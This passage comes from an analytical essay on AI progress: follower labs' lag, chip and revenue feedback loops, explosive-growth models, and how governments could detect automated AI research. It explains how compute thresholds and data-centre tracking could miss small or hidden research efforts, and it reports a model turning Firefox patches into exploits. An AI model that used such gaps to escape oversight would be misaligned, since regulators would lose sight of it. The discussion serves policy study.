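These lags are surprisingly short. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about a year behind. If distillation made up for a factor of three of that gap, the lag would be about six months, or roughly four if algorithms were also improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. The short lags are therefore consistent with substantial help from distillation, rapid algorithmic progress, or both.

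Benchmark scores may also make the followers look better than they are. Developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, and the longer lag in cybersecurity suggests that general scores miss some of the leaders' advantage. The choice of benchmark also matters. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55 for Kimi on a different index from the one Raschka used, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

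If leaders were losing the advantage of large data centres, the lag should be shrinking, but there is little sign of that. Epoch AI put it at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag seems to shrink and grow in cycles. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes how DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024. But when DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, it was 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, because OpenAI had introduced reasoning models first. R1 is still a good example of training with relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1.

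Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, compared with 10% in China. This fits the view that leading takes a lot of compute, though American companies also have more money and can attract more researchers. Chips alone are evidently not enough, since Amazon owns some of the largest AI data centres but its model Ergo came out about six months behind the frontier. Amazon may have trained Ergo on only a small part of its compute, because many of those data centres serve Anthropic.

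Even if the lag stays the same, it could matter much more in a fast takeoff. If progress were ten times faster than today, a company three months behind would be missing as much progress as the field now makes in two and a half years.

### The slower loops

Sceptics who think progress depends on chips still have to consider whether AI could speed up the supply of chips. It could do so by designing better chips, helping factories make more of them, or earning money to buy them.

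The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year, with a factor of 1.6 from using more chips and another 1.6 from using better ones. If AI took over chip design and doubled the rate at which chips improve, better chips would contribute a factor of 1.6², or about 2.6, and performance would grow roughly 4.1-fold a year. But each round of improvement would take longer with chips than with software, because a company can install better software on every chip it owns, whereas a better design doesn't improve the chips already in its data centres.

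Helping to make chips would probably take longer still, because AI would have to improve physical processes and equipment as well as designs. Production can sometimes rise quickly when the factories already exist. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65%, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. But production might not be able to keep doubling every quarter, because that would eventually require new factories.

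The revenue loop, in which better AI brings in money for more chips, is already running. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. But money could become a constraint. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by the third quarter of 2026, five of these companies were on course to invest more than their operations bring in, so they would need savings or outside finance. A case study of Anthropic in August nevertheless found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

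Computing infrastructure accounted for 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. Three more doublings would bring it to about 11%. Investment could hardly keep rising at that rate for long unless AI also made the whole economy grow much faster.

With the revenue loops included, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for self-sustaining acceleration is

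software loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on compute for research > 1.

Each term measures how strongly a gain in AI feeds back into further gains. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow. Adding two revenue terms of 0.25 and 0.2 would bring the total to 1.05, just enough for progress to accelerate. These values are illustrative. To use the formula, economists would need to know, among other things, how much a better model raises revenue.

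*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out when such loops combine into explosive growth, meaning growth faster than exponential. In its model, research in one sector of the economy makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

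This can happen with two technologies even when neither could do it alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.8% and the speed of chip progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the speed of chip progress by 0.5% and the speed of software progress by 0.4%. Speed here means the absolute gain per year, so a technology's growth rate rises only if its speed increases by a larger percentage than the technology itself. On its own, software would therefore have a falling growth rate, since 0.8 is less than 1, and so would chips, since 0.5 is also less than 1.

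Now let software improve by 1% and chips by 0.69%. The two speeds rise by

software: 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 1.08%

chips: 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.75%.

Both speeds have risen by more than the technologies have improved, so both growth rates increase. If each technology raised the other's speed by only 0.3%, the speeds would rise by slightly less than the technologies improved, and growth would slow. Whether growth speeds up therefore depends as much on how the fields affect each other as on progress within each one.

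Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Growth reached a singularity within six years, which is better read as a sign of very rapid acceleration than as a predicted date. This could happen even while people still had to do some tasks, as long as AI learned to do those tasks fast enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

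Six years is long compared with the months a software explosion could take. The combined loops matter most if software research cannot accelerate by itself. Explosive growth would still be possible in that case, but it would depend on factories, power stations and public consent, and people would have more time to anticipate it.

### Who could take part

Only a few countries can power data centres on the scale that American companies are planning. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but around half of France's and 90% of Britain's. China has the power but lacks the chips, and a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

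Far more organisations could match an existing AI ability. Colossus 2 is a gigawatt-scale site planned to hold the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, so 3,700 H100s would need only a few megawatts, which many universities, medium-sized companies and smaller governments could manage. Once someone publishes the trained model, others can use it without training their own.

Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could let one company or state outcompete everyone else, and they note that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power. But wider access also spreads dangerous abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A developer that finds such a danger only after publishing a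 model can't take back the downloaded copies.

### What governments could see

Rules based on computing power get weaker as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose a law applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, so a developer could then build it without coming under the law. The government could lower the limit every year, but the law would then cover more and more developers, many of them far from the frontier. Inspectors would also have to find sites of a few thousand chips, which are much easier to hide than a gigawatt campus. Eth and Davidson also warned that counting chips wouldn't reveal a software explosion.

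The main reply is that the most powerful AI would still need visible facilities. A company running millions of AI researchers needs many chips, and buildings that use as much power as a city are hard to conceal. Outsiders can already find many of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that, at its launch in late 2025, covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI was using satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44%. A government that can legally demand records could presumably find most of the rest.

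This is a good reply for the largest workforces, but a smaller group could run a substantial research programme without a huge data centre. If all of OpenAI's inference compute could run 20 million AI researchers, 1% of it could run 200,000, still far more than a frontier company's human staff. A workforce of any given size would also need fewer chips as running AI took less compute.

Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what happens inside it. Anthropic is listed as a user of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which belong to SpaceX's AI division. Nobody could tell from a satellite image which company's models were running there, or whether they were answering customers or designing their successors.

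Governments would also need information from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what the company has to measure. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms are improving, and how people oversee these systems. Independent auditors could check the reports.

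It would be useful to know how much inference compute each company devotes to research, because that limits the size of its automated workforce. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on the share of research spending that goes to inference compute and found none.
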